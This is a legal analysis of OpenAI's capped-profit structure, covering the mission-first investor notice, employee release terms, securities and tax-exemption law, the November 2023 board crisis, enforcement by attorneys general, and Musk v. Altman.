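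A conflict of interest would be harder to judge if the spending also served the research. Suppose the managers spent the $1 billion on chips at the market price, plainly a research expense, but one of them held shares in the supplier. If the agreement barred conflicted managers from voting on such purchases, much as OpenAI's 2019 rule barred them from voting on decisions about payouts, *Dieckman* suggests that a manager could not get around the ban by selling the shares before the vote and buying them back the next day.

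### The terms that OpenAI could enforce itself

The notice would mainly have helped OpenAI as a defence if an investor sued. Other parts of the agreement gave the company powers it could use without going to court, several of which appear in the published pages of the Aestas, LLC agreement.

| Section | When it applies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 and 7.2 | A member transfers an interest without the company's consent | The transfer is void against the company and other members |
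| 7.3(b) | A member leaves OpenAI, breaks the confidentiality rules, or meets one of several other conditions | The company may force the member to withdraw |
| 7.5(c) | A member who has withdrawn does not sign a release within 60 days | The member's units fall to zero, and the member must return any payouts received without entitlement |
| 7.8(g) | A former member still holds an interest | The company may buy it for cash at fair market value, whenever it likes |

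These terms specify what triggers them, who may act and what happens next. The lawyers also varied how much freedom the company had. It could refuse a member's request to withdraw in its "sole and absolute discretion", but it could expel a member on the ground that their membership would seriously harm its interests only if it believed this in good faith. Lawyers this careful are unlikely to have left the managers' duties to a few sentences on the cover, which is another reason to think that those duties were set mainly by Section 6.4.

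A member who withdrew also lost the right to see the company's books. Former members could pay a major accounting firm to review the financial statements once a year, but the firm could tell them only whether they had received the payouts they were due. An investor with a good claim against the managers might therefore have struggled to discover it.

The release had the most serious consequences for employees. OpenAI (2024) used a standard letter to remind people who resigned that they had to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested (already earned) units. By signing, they gave up claims for breach of the implied covenant and, as far as the law allowed, claims for fraud, unpaid wages and whistleblowing. Delaware law does not let an operating agreement eliminate the covenant, but people can generally settle claims over past events, so OpenAI could ask departing employees to give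 up any covenant claims they already had.

The published Aestas terms required a general release of claims, in a form acceptable to the company. In the 2024 document, OpenAI also required departing staff to keep its terms secret and not to disparage the company, and it reserved the right to recover their units if they broke these promises. Staff had joined a company that might never make a profit, but by 2024 their units were worth so much that refusing to sign would be very expensive.

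The terms caused an outcry when they became public in May 2024. Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He said that the provision should never have been in the company's documents and that he had not known what was happening. His signature is on the April 2023 agreement, though he may not have read every clause. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. This promise protected them less than an amendment removing the company's power to cancel the units would have.

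### November 2023

OpenAI Nonprofit's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, which gave investors reason to find out how well their rights protected them. Fortune (2023) reported the next day that angry investors were campaigning for his return. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and Brockman. Mathews (2023) reported that some venture capital firms were exploring legal action against the board while still pressing for Altman's reinstatement, because their investments might become worthless if he went to Microsoft.

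*OpenAI investors considering suing the board after CEO's abrupt firing* (Tong, Hu and Godoy) also reported that investors were discussing their options with legal advisers. The investors had hundreds of millions of dollars at risk. Microsoft owned 49 per cent of the for-profit company, according to the version of the story in Carrier Management (2023). A stake that size would usually give a shareholder a large say in who sat on the board, but at OpenAI the nonprofit's board controlled the business and investors had no vote on its members.

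The lawyers Reuters consulted doubted the investors' chances. Paul Weitzel, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, said the investors would have a weak case because the law gives boards wide freedom to make business decisions, including bad ones. He added that using an LLC might further protect the nonprofit's directors. Minor Myers of the University of Connecticut thought the employees had more leverage over the board than the venture capitalists.

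The terms of the notice support that assessment. Investors would have had to show that the directors owed them a duty, and the directors' main duties were to the charity. Even if the investors had shown this, they would have been challenging the choice of a chief executive, which is a normal part of running a company. The directors did not need to prove that dismissing Altman was good for profits, since the company had disclaimed any obligation to make a profit. The investors' best argument might have been that the dismissal did nothing for the mission either, but disagreeing with the board about its mission would not in itself have given them a right to damages.

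The investors do not appear to have sued, so no court tested any of this. NDTV reported that by the Monday after Altman's dismissal, most of OpenAI's more than 700 employees had threatened to resign unless the board was replaced. Although the operating agreement could stop investors from demanding a profit, it could not stop employees from leaving for the jobs Microsoft was offering them. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive with a mostly new board.

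## The warning under securities law and tax law

Delaware law let OpenAI limit by contract what its managers owed to investors, but federal law left it much less freedom. The seller of an investment must not lie about it, whatever the buyer has signed. And a charity that goes into business with private investors can lose its tax exemption if those investors take control. The boxed notice helped OpenAI under both securities and tax law. It gave OpenAI a good answer to any investor who later complained of being misled about their prospects, and the mission-first clause resembles wording that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had accepted in a ruling about hospitals.

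### Why the interests were still securities

Federal securities law covers "investment contracts" as well as shares and bonds. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court defined an investment contract as a scheme in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others. Outside investments in OpenAI LP fit that definition well, because the investors put in money, had almost no say in management, and hoped that OpenAI's researchers would earn them a return.

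Courts look at the economic reality of a deal, not its label, so investors who think of their money as a donation may still expect a profit in the legal sense. In *United Housing Foundation v. Forman* (1975), the Supreme Court held that shares in a New York housing cooperative were not securities, even though the cooperative called them "stock", because residents bought them to get an apartment. Conversely, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a donation, but also told them in 2019 that they could "get a capped return if we succeed at our mission". That gave them a possible profit to expect, even though no one had promised them one.

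OpenAI's lawyers treated the interests as securities, noting on the cover of the Aestas, LLC agreement that the company had not registered the interests under the Securities Act of 1933.

Registration requires a company to file a detailed prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can avoid this by selling securities privately, most often under Rule 506, which lets them raise any amount from "accredited investors". These include large institutions and people worth more than $1 million, not counting their homes. Such buyers can supposedly look after themselves and afford a loss. A separate exemption, Rule 701, covers interests that private companies give their employees as pay.

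To keep Aestas, LLC private, its lawyers wrote terms that voided any transfer that would require registration, amount to trading on a public market, or leave the company with more than 2,000 holders of record. Above that number, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 can require a company to publish regular reports. People with interests in OpenAI therefore did not get the public disclosures that buyers of listed shares rely on, so what OpenAI told them directly mattered more.

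### What a warning can excuse

A private sale is exempt from registration but not from the ban on fraud. The SEC's Rule 10b-5 prohibits untrue statements of material fact in the sale of a security, as well as omissions of material fact that make other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Investors who sue must also prove that the seller deceived them knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on the deception, and that it caused their loss.

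A warning can defeat such a claim under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which holds that a forecast does not mislead a reasonable investor if it comes with specific warnings about what could go wrong. In a leading case, investors who had bought bonds in the Taj Mahal, Donald Trump's casino in Atlantic City, sued over a statement in the prospectus that the casino was expected to earn enough to pay its debts. In 1993 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claims because the prospectus had also described the project's particular risks, including its unprecedented size. The court added that a vague or boilerplate warning would ordinarily not be enough.

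The lines in OpenAI's notice about high risk and lost capital are boilerplate and would do worse under that test than the sentences on reinvestment and on the lack of any duty to make a profit. Those sentences are specific and describe how an investor could end up with nothing even if the company did well. OpenAI would have had a strong defence against an investor who said it had exaggerated the chance of payouts. The notice would have helped much less if OpenAI had exaggerated how well its models worked.

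Congress gave forecasts a similar protection by statute in 1995, but excluded companies that do not file public reports, as well as offerings by partnerships and LLCs. OpenAI would have had to rely on the older doctrine that judges developed.

OpenAI's lawyers have since cited the notice as proof of what investors knew, although not in a securities case. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they wrote that investors "were clearly notified" of the mission's priority. They quoted the ranking of duties, the disclaimer of any obligation to make a profit and the freedom to reinvest, but not the line about donations. The quotations appear in their account of the 2019 transaction, but they cited only OpenAI's 2019 announcement and its structure page, so the response is weak evidence of what the first investors read.

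#### The limits

Under securities law, warning investors about future risks does not excuse lying to them about present facts. In 1996 a federal judge in New York compared such a warning to telling a hiking companion to watch out for a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

The 1933 and 1934 Acts also void any term that would make buyers waive the statutes' protection in advance. OpenAI therefore could not make investors agree never to sue for securities fraud, though it could warn them that they might never see a return. The release that departing Aestas members had to sign could probably still cover past securities claims that they knew about.

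Suppose a pension fund pays $20 million for an interest in a company that gives investors the same warning as OpenAI. The managers tell the fund that it may never see a return, but forecast that the company will break even within three years. A rival then releases a better model, the company keeps losing money, and the fund sells its interest for $5 million. If the fund sued over the forecast, it would almost certainly lose, because the managers believed it and had warned the fund about this outcome.

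Now suppose the managers knew before the sale that a customer responsible for 40 per cent of revenue had cancelled its contract, and hid this from the fund. If their presentation listed the customer as current, they made a false statement of present fact, and the notice would not protect them.

The fund's case would be harder if the managers had kept quiet. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not breach the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements. The fund would need to find a statement that the silence made misleading, such as the forecast, which implied that the managers knew of nothing that already undermined it. The fund could also cite a warning that the company "could" lose major customers, because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has held that presenting a risk as hypothetical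 can mislead investors if it has already come true.

Even then, the fund would have to show that the hidden cancellation caused its loss. If the interest lost value only because of the rival's model, the fund would recover nothing.

### Why the money was not a gift

OpenAI advised investors to think of their money as a donation, but American tax law would not have let them deduct it as a gift. The German technology site Heise misunderstood the advice, telling readers in *Investments are donations* that OpenAI was warning investors that "investments are donations".

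One obstacle to a tax deduction is that the money went to OpenAI LP or OpenAI Global, LLC. Donors can deduct gifts to charities, but these were profit-making companies with outside owners. Someone who wanted a deduction could have given the money to OpenAI Nonprofit instead.

The other is that investors got something in return. In *Commissioner v. Duberstein* (1960), a businessman received a Cadillac from a business contact to whom he had recommended customers. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the car was taxable income, and said a gift is given out of "detached and disinterested generosity". The case was about the recipient's taxes, but courts have also applied the test to donors.

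*United States v. American Bar Endowment* (1986) is closer to the question. Lawyers bought group insurance through a charity, which kept the refunds the insurers would otherwise have paid the lawyers. Some of them claimed part of their premiums as a donation. The Supreme Court rejected their claims because they had not shown that they knowingly paid more than the insurance was worth and meant the excess as a gift.

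An OpenAI investor who paid $10 million for an interest worth $10 million made no gift. If the interest was worth only $6 million and the investor knowingly overpaid out of generosity, the extra $4 million would look more like a gift, but it would still have gone to a for-profit partnership rather than a charity. An investor who lost everything could normally claim a capital loss, as with any other failed investment.

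The line may have been more useful to a charitable foundation such as Reid Hoffman's. Private foundations generally have to spend about 5 per cent of their assets on charitable purposes each year. They can count an investment towards that amount if its main purpose is charitable and making money is not a significant purpose. However, the tax rules also consider whether a purely profit-seeking investor would accept the same terms, and Khosla Ventures invested too. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how Hoffman's foundation classified its investment.

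### What the IRS asks of a charity with investors

OpenAI Nonprofit had more at stake under tax law than its investors did. To keep its tax exemption, the nonprofit had to operate "exclusively" for charitable purposes, which in practice meant it could not have a substantial non-charitable purpose, such as making its investors rich.

*OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) reports that the nonprofit applied for its tax exemption in September 2016. An Associated Press report reposted as *The Ultimate Objective Is to Make AI Self-Aware & Autonomous* (2024) adds that the nonprofit had no plans for joint ventures at the time. The IRS therefore presumably did not consider anything like OpenAI LP when it granted the exemption. Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, told Beaty that a charity may change its plans if it reports the changes on its annual tax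 returns, as OpenAI had done.

The main guidance on ventures between charities and profit-seeking partners is the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998). A revenue ruling is an official explanation of how the IRS applies tax law to a given set of facts. Here, the IRS treated a partnership's activities as the charity's own, then asked whether taking part furthered a charitable purpose and whether the arrangement let the charity act exclusively for that purpose, with only incidental benefit to the profit-seeking partners.

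The IRS applied this test to two imaginary charities. Each put its hospital and all its other operating assets into an LLC that it owned with a for-profit company.

The charity that kept its exemption appointed three of the LLC's five board members. The board had to approve the budget, payouts, senior appointments and other major decisions. An independent company managed the hospital. The LLC's governing documents stated that the board members' duty to promote the community's health "overrides any duty they may have" to run the LLC for its owners' financial benefit. If the two duties conflicted, they had to put the community first "without regard to the consequences for maximizing profitability".

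The charity that lost its exemption appointed only three of the six board members, so it could not start a new health programme without the support of a member its partner had appointed. A subsidiary of the partner managed the hospital and could renew its own contract. The documents did not require the LLC to serve charitable purposes, so it could have turned away people who could not pay.

The two cases differ in so many ways that no single feature explains the outcome. The safest course for a charity's lawyers was to copy as much of the successful arrangement as they could.

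### How close OpenAI came

The mission-first clause closely matches the "overrides" wording. Both put a public purpose before any duty to make money for the owners. The table compares the approved hospital with what OpenAI disclosed in 2019 and 2023.

| | Approved hospital venture | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | The members of the LLC's board | "The Company" |
| What comes first | The health of a broad section of the community | The mission and the Charter's principles |
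| What gives way | Any duty to run it for the owners' financial benefit | "Any obligation to generate a profit" |
| Who controls it | The charity, with three of five board seats | OpenAI Nonprofit, through OpenAI GP |
| Personal stakes | No director of the charity has an interest in the for-profit partner | A minority of the nonprofit's board may hold stakes in the partnership |
| Payouts | In proportion to ownership | Capped for investors, with the excess going to the nonprofit |

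OpenAI's version is weaker in one important way, because it puts the duty on "the Company", while the IRS described a duty on the people who ran the venture. Section 6.4 of the operating agreement may have filled that gap. The hospital's duty was also easier to check, because anyone could see whether it was treating poor patients. It is much harder to tell whether a new chatbot helps ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

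The payouts are harder to compare. In the ruling, the for-profit partner wanted "a reasonable rate of return". A hundred times the original stake seems like more than that, but investors in a risky start-up usually expect most of their investments to fail. An investor with a 2 per cent chance of the full payout and a 98 per cent chance of nothing would, on average, only double its money. The IRS set no numerical limit, and the hospital it approved had no profit cap.

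The charity also needs to get fair value for what it contributes. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that OpenAI Nonprofit transferred assets to the new company in 2019 in exchange for a capped stake of equal value, based on an independent valuation. The stake was in addition to the nonprofit's right to the profits above the caps.

In *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, Jones (2026), a law professor at Florida A&M University, applies the ruling to OpenAI. Jones writes that Microsoft agreed that the charity would have no duty to enrich it, and that tax law "insists on that stipulation". The claim about tax law goes too far, because the IRS weighed all the facts and did not make any one clause compulsory. Jones also dates the change in tax law to 1998, but in 1980 the Tax Court had already let a charitable theatre keep its exemption after it raised money for a play through a limited partnership. As at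 OpenAI LP, the charity was the general partner and the investors had no control over it.

The article is less reliable on Microsoft. Jones applied the 100-times cap to a $13 billion investment and calculated a possible payout of $1.3 trillion. OpenAI had announced that cap only for its first-round investors, and Microsoft was not one of them.

No public document shows that OpenAI's lawyers consulted the ruling when they wrote the clause, but they were clearly thinking about the exemption. In its tax return for 2021, available on ProPublica, the nonprofit reported taking "extensive steps to safeguard its exempt status", including control of the general partner and the terms of the partnership agreement. The return's phrase about giving priority to exempt purposes over profits closely follows the IRS's instructions for the form, so it does not reveal the agreement's exact words. It does show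 that OpenAI presented the ranking of duties as a tax safeguard.

In a memorandum on a surgery centre that a hospital ran with a private partner, IRS staff also noted that the operating agreement had no clause for conflicts of this kind. A competent tax adviser would have recommended something like the mission-first clause, so it is reasonable to infer that the ruling influenced it, directly or through standard practice. But OpenAI's founders could also have wanted the clause because they had promised in the Charter to put humanity first.

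### Control in practice

A clause that puts the mission first is of little use if the charity cannot enforce it. St. David's, a charitable hospital system in Austin, Texas, faced this problem after it formed a partnership in 1996 with HCA, a for-profit hospital chain. The IRS decided that St. David's had given up control and was no longer tax-exempt. St. David's paid the tax under protest and sued for a refund.

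A lower court ruled for the hospital without a trial, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ruling. In *St. David's Health Care System versus United States of America*, Judge Garza (2003) explained that a charity loses its exemption if for-profit partners have "either formal or effective control", even if the partnership does a lot of charitable work.

St. David's partnership agreement required the manager to run the hospitals for the community's benefit. The government objected that the agreement did not expressly put charity above other goals, but the court found the wording good enough. OpenAI's clause is stronger on that point because it does set that priority. But Garza added that the St. David's clause could not protect the charity "standing alone", because St. David's also needed an effective way to enforce it.

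The court doubted that St. David's had effective control of the partnership. The manager was an HCA subsidiary with a contract until 2050, and St. David's was unlikely to go to court over every bad decision. The chief executive was supposed to report each year on care for the poor but apparently did not do so until the IRS began its audit, and St. David's did not claim to have punished the omission. St. David's could threaten to dissolve the partnership in some circumstances, but neither partner could then compete in Austin for two years. HCA would have survived because it had hospitals all over the country, while St. David's worked only in Austin.

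The appeals court sent the case back for trial, and in March 2004 a jury found for St. David's. The hospital had only 45.9 per cent of the partnership and half the seats on its board, according to Mondaq's *Federal Jury Issues Taxpayer Favored Ruling in Whole Hospital Joint Venture*. The government decided not to appeal. *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004) reports that a defeat could have cost the hospital nearly $40 million. The verdict shows that a charity can win without a majority, but it did not change the appeals court's rule. The Ninth Circuit, which covers OpenAI's home state of California, had reached a similar conclusion about effective control in a 2001 case on a surgery centre.

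On paper, OpenAI Nonprofit had far more control than St. David's. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, explain that it owned and controlled OpenAI GP, which was the general partner of OpenAI LP and managed the LLC in which Microsoft had invested. They warned that even a carefully designed structure fails if board members do not do their duty to the charity, and thought that the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 may have been doing that duty.

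Altman's return within days raised the question of who had effective control of OpenAI. Jones argued that Microsoft had engineered his return, and that this proved its economic power was greater than the charity's legal power. Responding to similar criticism, OpenAI's lawyers said that Microsoft had never controlled the company. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and had held a non-voting observer's place for less than a year.

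One episode is probably not enough to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The employees' threat to resign was at least as important, and the board still had the legal power to refuse. But the Fifth Circuit asked whether St. David's would realistically use its powers, and OpenAI's board had just found that using its greatest power could destroy the company. An IRS examiner would have good reason to ask whether the board would use that power again.

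In April 2025, a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. Their *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) also alleged that OpenAI Nonprofit was violating its tax-exempt status. OpenAI's lawyers denied this and compared the company to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, where a charity also controls a profit-making business. The comparison is not very helpful, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its subsidiary and does not share the profits with outside investors. California's attorney general has left the question of the exemption to the IRS, which does not appear to have challenged it publicly.

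## Who could enforce the duty to the mission

The IRS could revoke OpenAI Nonprofit's tax exemption, but it could not make OpenAI put its mission first. To do that, someone would have needed the right to sue OpenAI over the mission. The mission-first clause could protect managers from investors without giving anyone that right.

Suppose OpenAI had a new model that would earn $2 billion a year, but its safety staff thought the model was dangerous. The clause would help the managers defend themselves if they shelved the model and an investor sued over the lost profits. It would make no difference if they released the model for the money, unless someone could enforce the clause against them. Many contracts provide only a defence. For example, a company may reserve the right to give to charity before it pays bonuses, which stops staff from complaining about a donation but doesn't let any charity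 demand one.

Lawyers call the right to bring a particular claim "standing". Courts usually grant it only to people who have personally been harmed, which makes it hard to say who could enforce a duty meant to benefit all of humanity.

### The board, the investors and the staff

OpenAI Nonprofit's board was the obvious enforcer, and it could usually act without going to court. Through OpenAI GP, the manager, it could stop a product launch, refuse a payout or replace the executives. But these powers were no help if the board itself neglected the mission.

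An outvoted director might then have been able to sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a California college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into an ordinary medical school. California's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed, partly because trustees are more likely than the state to notice that a charity is going wrong. A director of OpenAI Nonprofit could have cited *Holt* and asked a judge to block a particular decision. OpenAI would probably have replied that the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law determines who can sue its board. No sitting director is known to have brought such a suit.

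Investors were parties to the operating agreement, and a party can ask a court to declare what a contract means or to order the other side to comply. Members of a Delaware LLC can also sue on the company's behalf. But an investor who sued OpenAI for putting profit first would be asking the court to reduce the investor's own return. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation might conceivably have wanted that, but Khosla Ventures and Microsoft had little reason to want it. Damages would also be hard to prove, since the investor would have gained from the breach.

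Many employees held their interests through Aestas, LLC, whose notice put the duty on Aestas. To enforce the duty of OpenAI Global, LLC, they would have had to overcome the objection that they belonged to a different company. They would also have been suing an employer with considerable power over their units. In November 2023, their threat to resign was far more effective than a lawsuit was likely to be, although they used it to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to protect the mission.

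In April 2025 a group of former employees asked the court to accept a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. People who file such a brief can inform the judge but cannot ask for anything on their own behalf. In theirs, the former employees called the charity's control of the company a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI's lawyers then quoted the brief as evidence that the 2019 structure had served the mission.

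### Donors and the public

A donor to a charity normally cannot sue over how the charity spends the money. The main exceptions are gifts whose terms give the donor that right and gifts that create a charitable trust, which requires the recipient to use the property for a particular charitable purpose. Courts have become more willing to let the person who created such a trust enforce it. Even then, the donor does not usually get the money back. The court can order the people in charge to repay the charity what they took, or remove them.

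The mission's beneficiaries have even less power. The law leaves the public's interest in a charity to the state's attorney general. Otherwise, anyone who might benefit from safe AGI could sue OpenAI, including any of the more than 500 million people who, by its count, were using ChatGPT in May 2025.

Members of the public can ask the attorney general to act. The consumer group Public Citizen did so more than once. *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* describes a letter in which the group urged California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. The coalition that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 wanted him to block the planned restructuring, have the charity's assets properly valued, and distribute them to charities independent of OpenAI. The attorney general can decline such requests, and the people who make them generally can't force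 a lawsuit.

California's attorney general can also let a private person, called a relator, sue on the state's behalf. Relators are not supposed to have a personal stake in the outcome. Musk and Shivon Zilis applied for this status, and the attorney general's office refused in April 2025. MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, who wrote that it appeared Musk "seeks the charitable assets for his own use".

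That was a reasonable objection, because two months earlier Musk had led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that the office also did not see how his action served the public interest. OpenAI promptly sent the decision to the judge in Musk's case, in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025), but the office had not found that OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk asked the office to review its decision, and in June Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

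### The attorneys general

The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in the best position to sue, and neither needed to show personal harm. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI Nonprofit is incorporated there, and Bonta had it because the charity holds its assets in California. A California statute gives Bonta's office "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities comply with their founding documents.

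An attorney general can ask a court to stop a transaction, remove directors or make them repay what the charity has lost. In 2002, for example, Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order that stopped the trust funding the Milton Hershey School from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. In its April 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the court did not think even an extra payment for control would make up for losing it. The parallel with OpenAI is fairly close, since in both cases a charity controlled a very valuable company, though the Hershey trust's purpose was to run a school, not to oversee the company's work.

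The main Delaware authority on what a charity's directors owe is *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), which involved a family foundation that had made a stock deal with people who controlled it. Delaware's Supreme Court treated the foundation's directors much like the directors of a business, but said that because the foundation existed for a limited charitable purpose, the people in control had "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Any action that posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals would exceed the foundation's legal powers. Even approval by directors with no personal interest could not make a deal valid if it clearly threatened the foundation's purpose or assets.

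The ruling also protects directors. The court said judges should not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's valid decisions any more than they would a business's, and it let the stock deal stand. An attorney general would have a good case against directors who sold OpenAI's technology to a friend at half its value, but a much harder one against directors who honestly thought releasing a risky model would help humanity.

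### The Not For Private Gain argument

Not For Private Gain tried to connect these powers to the operating agreement. The signatories of its April letter included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, and ten former OpenAI employees. They tried to stop a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the company. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan on 5 May, and the group wrote a second letter about what might still be lost.

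In the May letter, Not For Private Gain told the attorneys general that OpenAI's duty to the mission was legally enforceable, and that they were the ones who could enforce it. The reasoning had three steps:

1. OpenAI Global, LLC had accepted, by contract, a duty to put the mission and the Charter first.
2. OpenAI Nonprofit managed the LLC through OpenAI GP, so its board had the power to make the LLC keep that duty.
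3. The attorneys general oversee the nonprofit's board, so they could act if it failed to use that power.

#### The contract

The first step depends on reading the mission-first clause as a duty that managers had to obey. Only the unpublished Section 6.4 could confirm that reading, but the group's April letter includes good evidence for it from Greg Brockman. On the day OpenAI announced the partnership in 2019, someone on the forum Hacker News asked him why OpenAI had not chosen to be a public benefit corporation. Brockman replied that it had needed to "custom-write rules", and the first he listed was "Fiduciary duty to the charter".

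Brockman's forum comment makes the group's reading of the clause more likely. He was a founder explaining the new structure on the day it became public, and he described a duty to the Charter, which is more than protection from investors. But the comment is not a contract, Brockman is not a lawyer, and he did not say who owed the duty or who could enforce it.

The attorneys general may not have needed the first step. The nonprofit's directors had to use all of its powers, including its power over the company, for the charity's purpose, whether or not the operating agreement mentioned the mission. Without the clause that shielded managers from investors, however, the directors might have had the excuse that OpenAI GP, as manager, owed investors loyalty and could not simply sacrifice their profits. By weakening that excuse, the clause also made it easier to hold the board to the mission.

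#### The charity's control

The second step is the strongest in theory because the nonprofit owned OpenAI GP. Altman also told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the profit-making subsidiary was "subject to this mission" and that each director had to further the mission.

The argument still holds despite the board's trouble in using its greatest power in November 2023, because directors can be at fault for failing to use a power they have. But a board that refused to dismiss a chief executive could cite that trouble in its defence, arguing that dismissal would drive away the staff and destroy the charity's most valuable asset. Under *Oberly*, protecting that asset was part of the board's job.

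#### The attorneys general's oversight

The attorneys general clearly had authority over the nonprofit's board, but proving a breach would have been difficult. In its April letter, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had reportedly cut the time it spent testing models for safety, and that it had not given its safety team the 20 per cent of computing power it had promised. Even if both complaints were true, the directors could reply that OpenAI had to keep up with its competitors. They could cite the Charter, which was supposed to restrain the company but also says that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective.

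An attorney general could more easily enforce the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious, like-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. If a rival plainly met those conditions and OpenAI kept competing, the attorney general would have a definite promise to point to. But OpenAI could still deny that the rival shared its values or was close enough to building AGI.

#### Changing the agreement

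The people who made a contract can change it, a weakness in any contractual duty that the three steps leave out. The amendment terms for OpenAI Global, LLC are not public. Under Delaware law, an LLC agreement can set its own rules for amendment, and if it has none, all members normally have to agree to a change. Many agreements let the manager make at least some changes alone.

Of those who had a say, only the nonprofit was likely to defend the clause. Investors had no financial reason to keep a term that put their profits second. If the nonprofit's board also wanted to remove it, the public could not have insisted on keeping it, because the public was not a party to the contract. The board had already rewritten the nonprofit's legal purpose once, in April 2020.

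Charity law was therefore a more durable protection than the contract. The nonprofit's directors could not remove their duties under *Oberly* by amendment, and an attorney general could have argued that deleting the clause threatened the charity's purpose. This made the attorneys general's consent important to any restructuring, and the clause's survival depended on their willingness to insist on it.

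### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI set out its position most fully on 15 May 2025, in a letter to Bonta from its outside lawyers. They were responding to the coalition's petition, but much of what they wrote also applies to Not For Private Gain.

The lawyers' best argument was that a poorly funded charity could not have carried out the mission. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. If OpenAI had refused outside money, companies with no charitable mission would have overtaken it, and its promises to humanity would have mattered very little. The lawyers added that the structure was still driving investors away. Many had declined to join recent funding rounds, and those who did invest had made their money conditional on changes. On this view, directors who attracted investors were serving the mission and so doing their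 duty.

The lawyers also denied that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. For the sake of argument, they accepted the petition's premise that all of the nonprofit's assets were in such a trust. They wrote that those assets were mainly its stakes in the profit-making company and that nobody had diverted them to private use. They also argued that the nonprofit had received fair value for what it transferred in 2019, and that giving employees a share of the profits served the charity because it was necessary for recruiting them.

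They argued that the court cases cited in the petition differed from OpenAI's. One was about telemarketers who raised money for charities under false pretences, and another was about a nonprofit that allegedly gave its assets to its own members for nothing. They said OpenAI had done nothing like this and planned to leave the nonprofit in control.

This is a strong answer to the charge that someone had taken the charity's money. It is less convincing as evidence that OpenAI had followed the mission, because a charity can become very rich while neglecting its purpose. In *Holt*, the court insisted that charities use contributions only for the purposes for which they received them. The enormous growth of OpenAI Nonprofit's stake does not show that OpenAI was making AGI safe or sharing its benefits widely.

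The lawyers wrote that Microsoft and the other investors had invested "with profit always subordinated to the social mission", and they did not claim that OpenAI was free to ignore that mission. Their statement would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue later that the clause was only a warning to investors. But the lawyers did not say that anyone outside the company could enforce it.

OpenAI's lawyers also avoided the question of how much authority California had. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation, in OpenAI's case Delaware, to disputes about how directors run a corporation. The coalition had argued that this rule did not apply. The lawyers said there was no point in debating the matter while the company was cooperating with both attorneys general, and kept the argument for later.

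OpenAI was more combative in court. In its pleadings of April 2025, it portrayed Musk as a competitor who had tried to take down the company through press attacks, "harassing legal claims" and a sham bid. Even if that was true, his motives were relevant to whether he was a suitable person to enforce OpenAI's promises, not to whether OpenAI had kept them. The California attorney general's office had its own doubts about his suitability.

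### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk first sued OpenAI in California state court in February 2024, then filed a new suit in federal court that August. By November his complaint had 26 claims. The claims that reached trial were based on donations he had made to the nonprofit before OpenAI LP existed, and did not depend on the mission-first clause. He had never accepted OpenAI's offer of equity, so he was not a party to the operating agreement.

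He argued that these donations had created a charitable trust, and that Altman, Brockman and OpenAI had breached it by moving the charity's technology and staff into a profit-making company. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring immediately but offered an expedited trial. Fortune (2025) reported that she saw the existence of a charitable trust as the central question.

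There was some evidence for a trust, though it was thin. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes messages from 2015 in which Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later, Altman told Musk he planned a "pure play" nonprofit. Musk later gave about $38 million.

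Musk's lawyers treated this exchange as a condition on the gifts. It could equally have been the start of a negotiation in which nobody settled the terms. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the donations were not specific enough to create a trust, and that the nonprofit had spent the money years earlier. They also said Musk had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business and so did not deserve the court's help.

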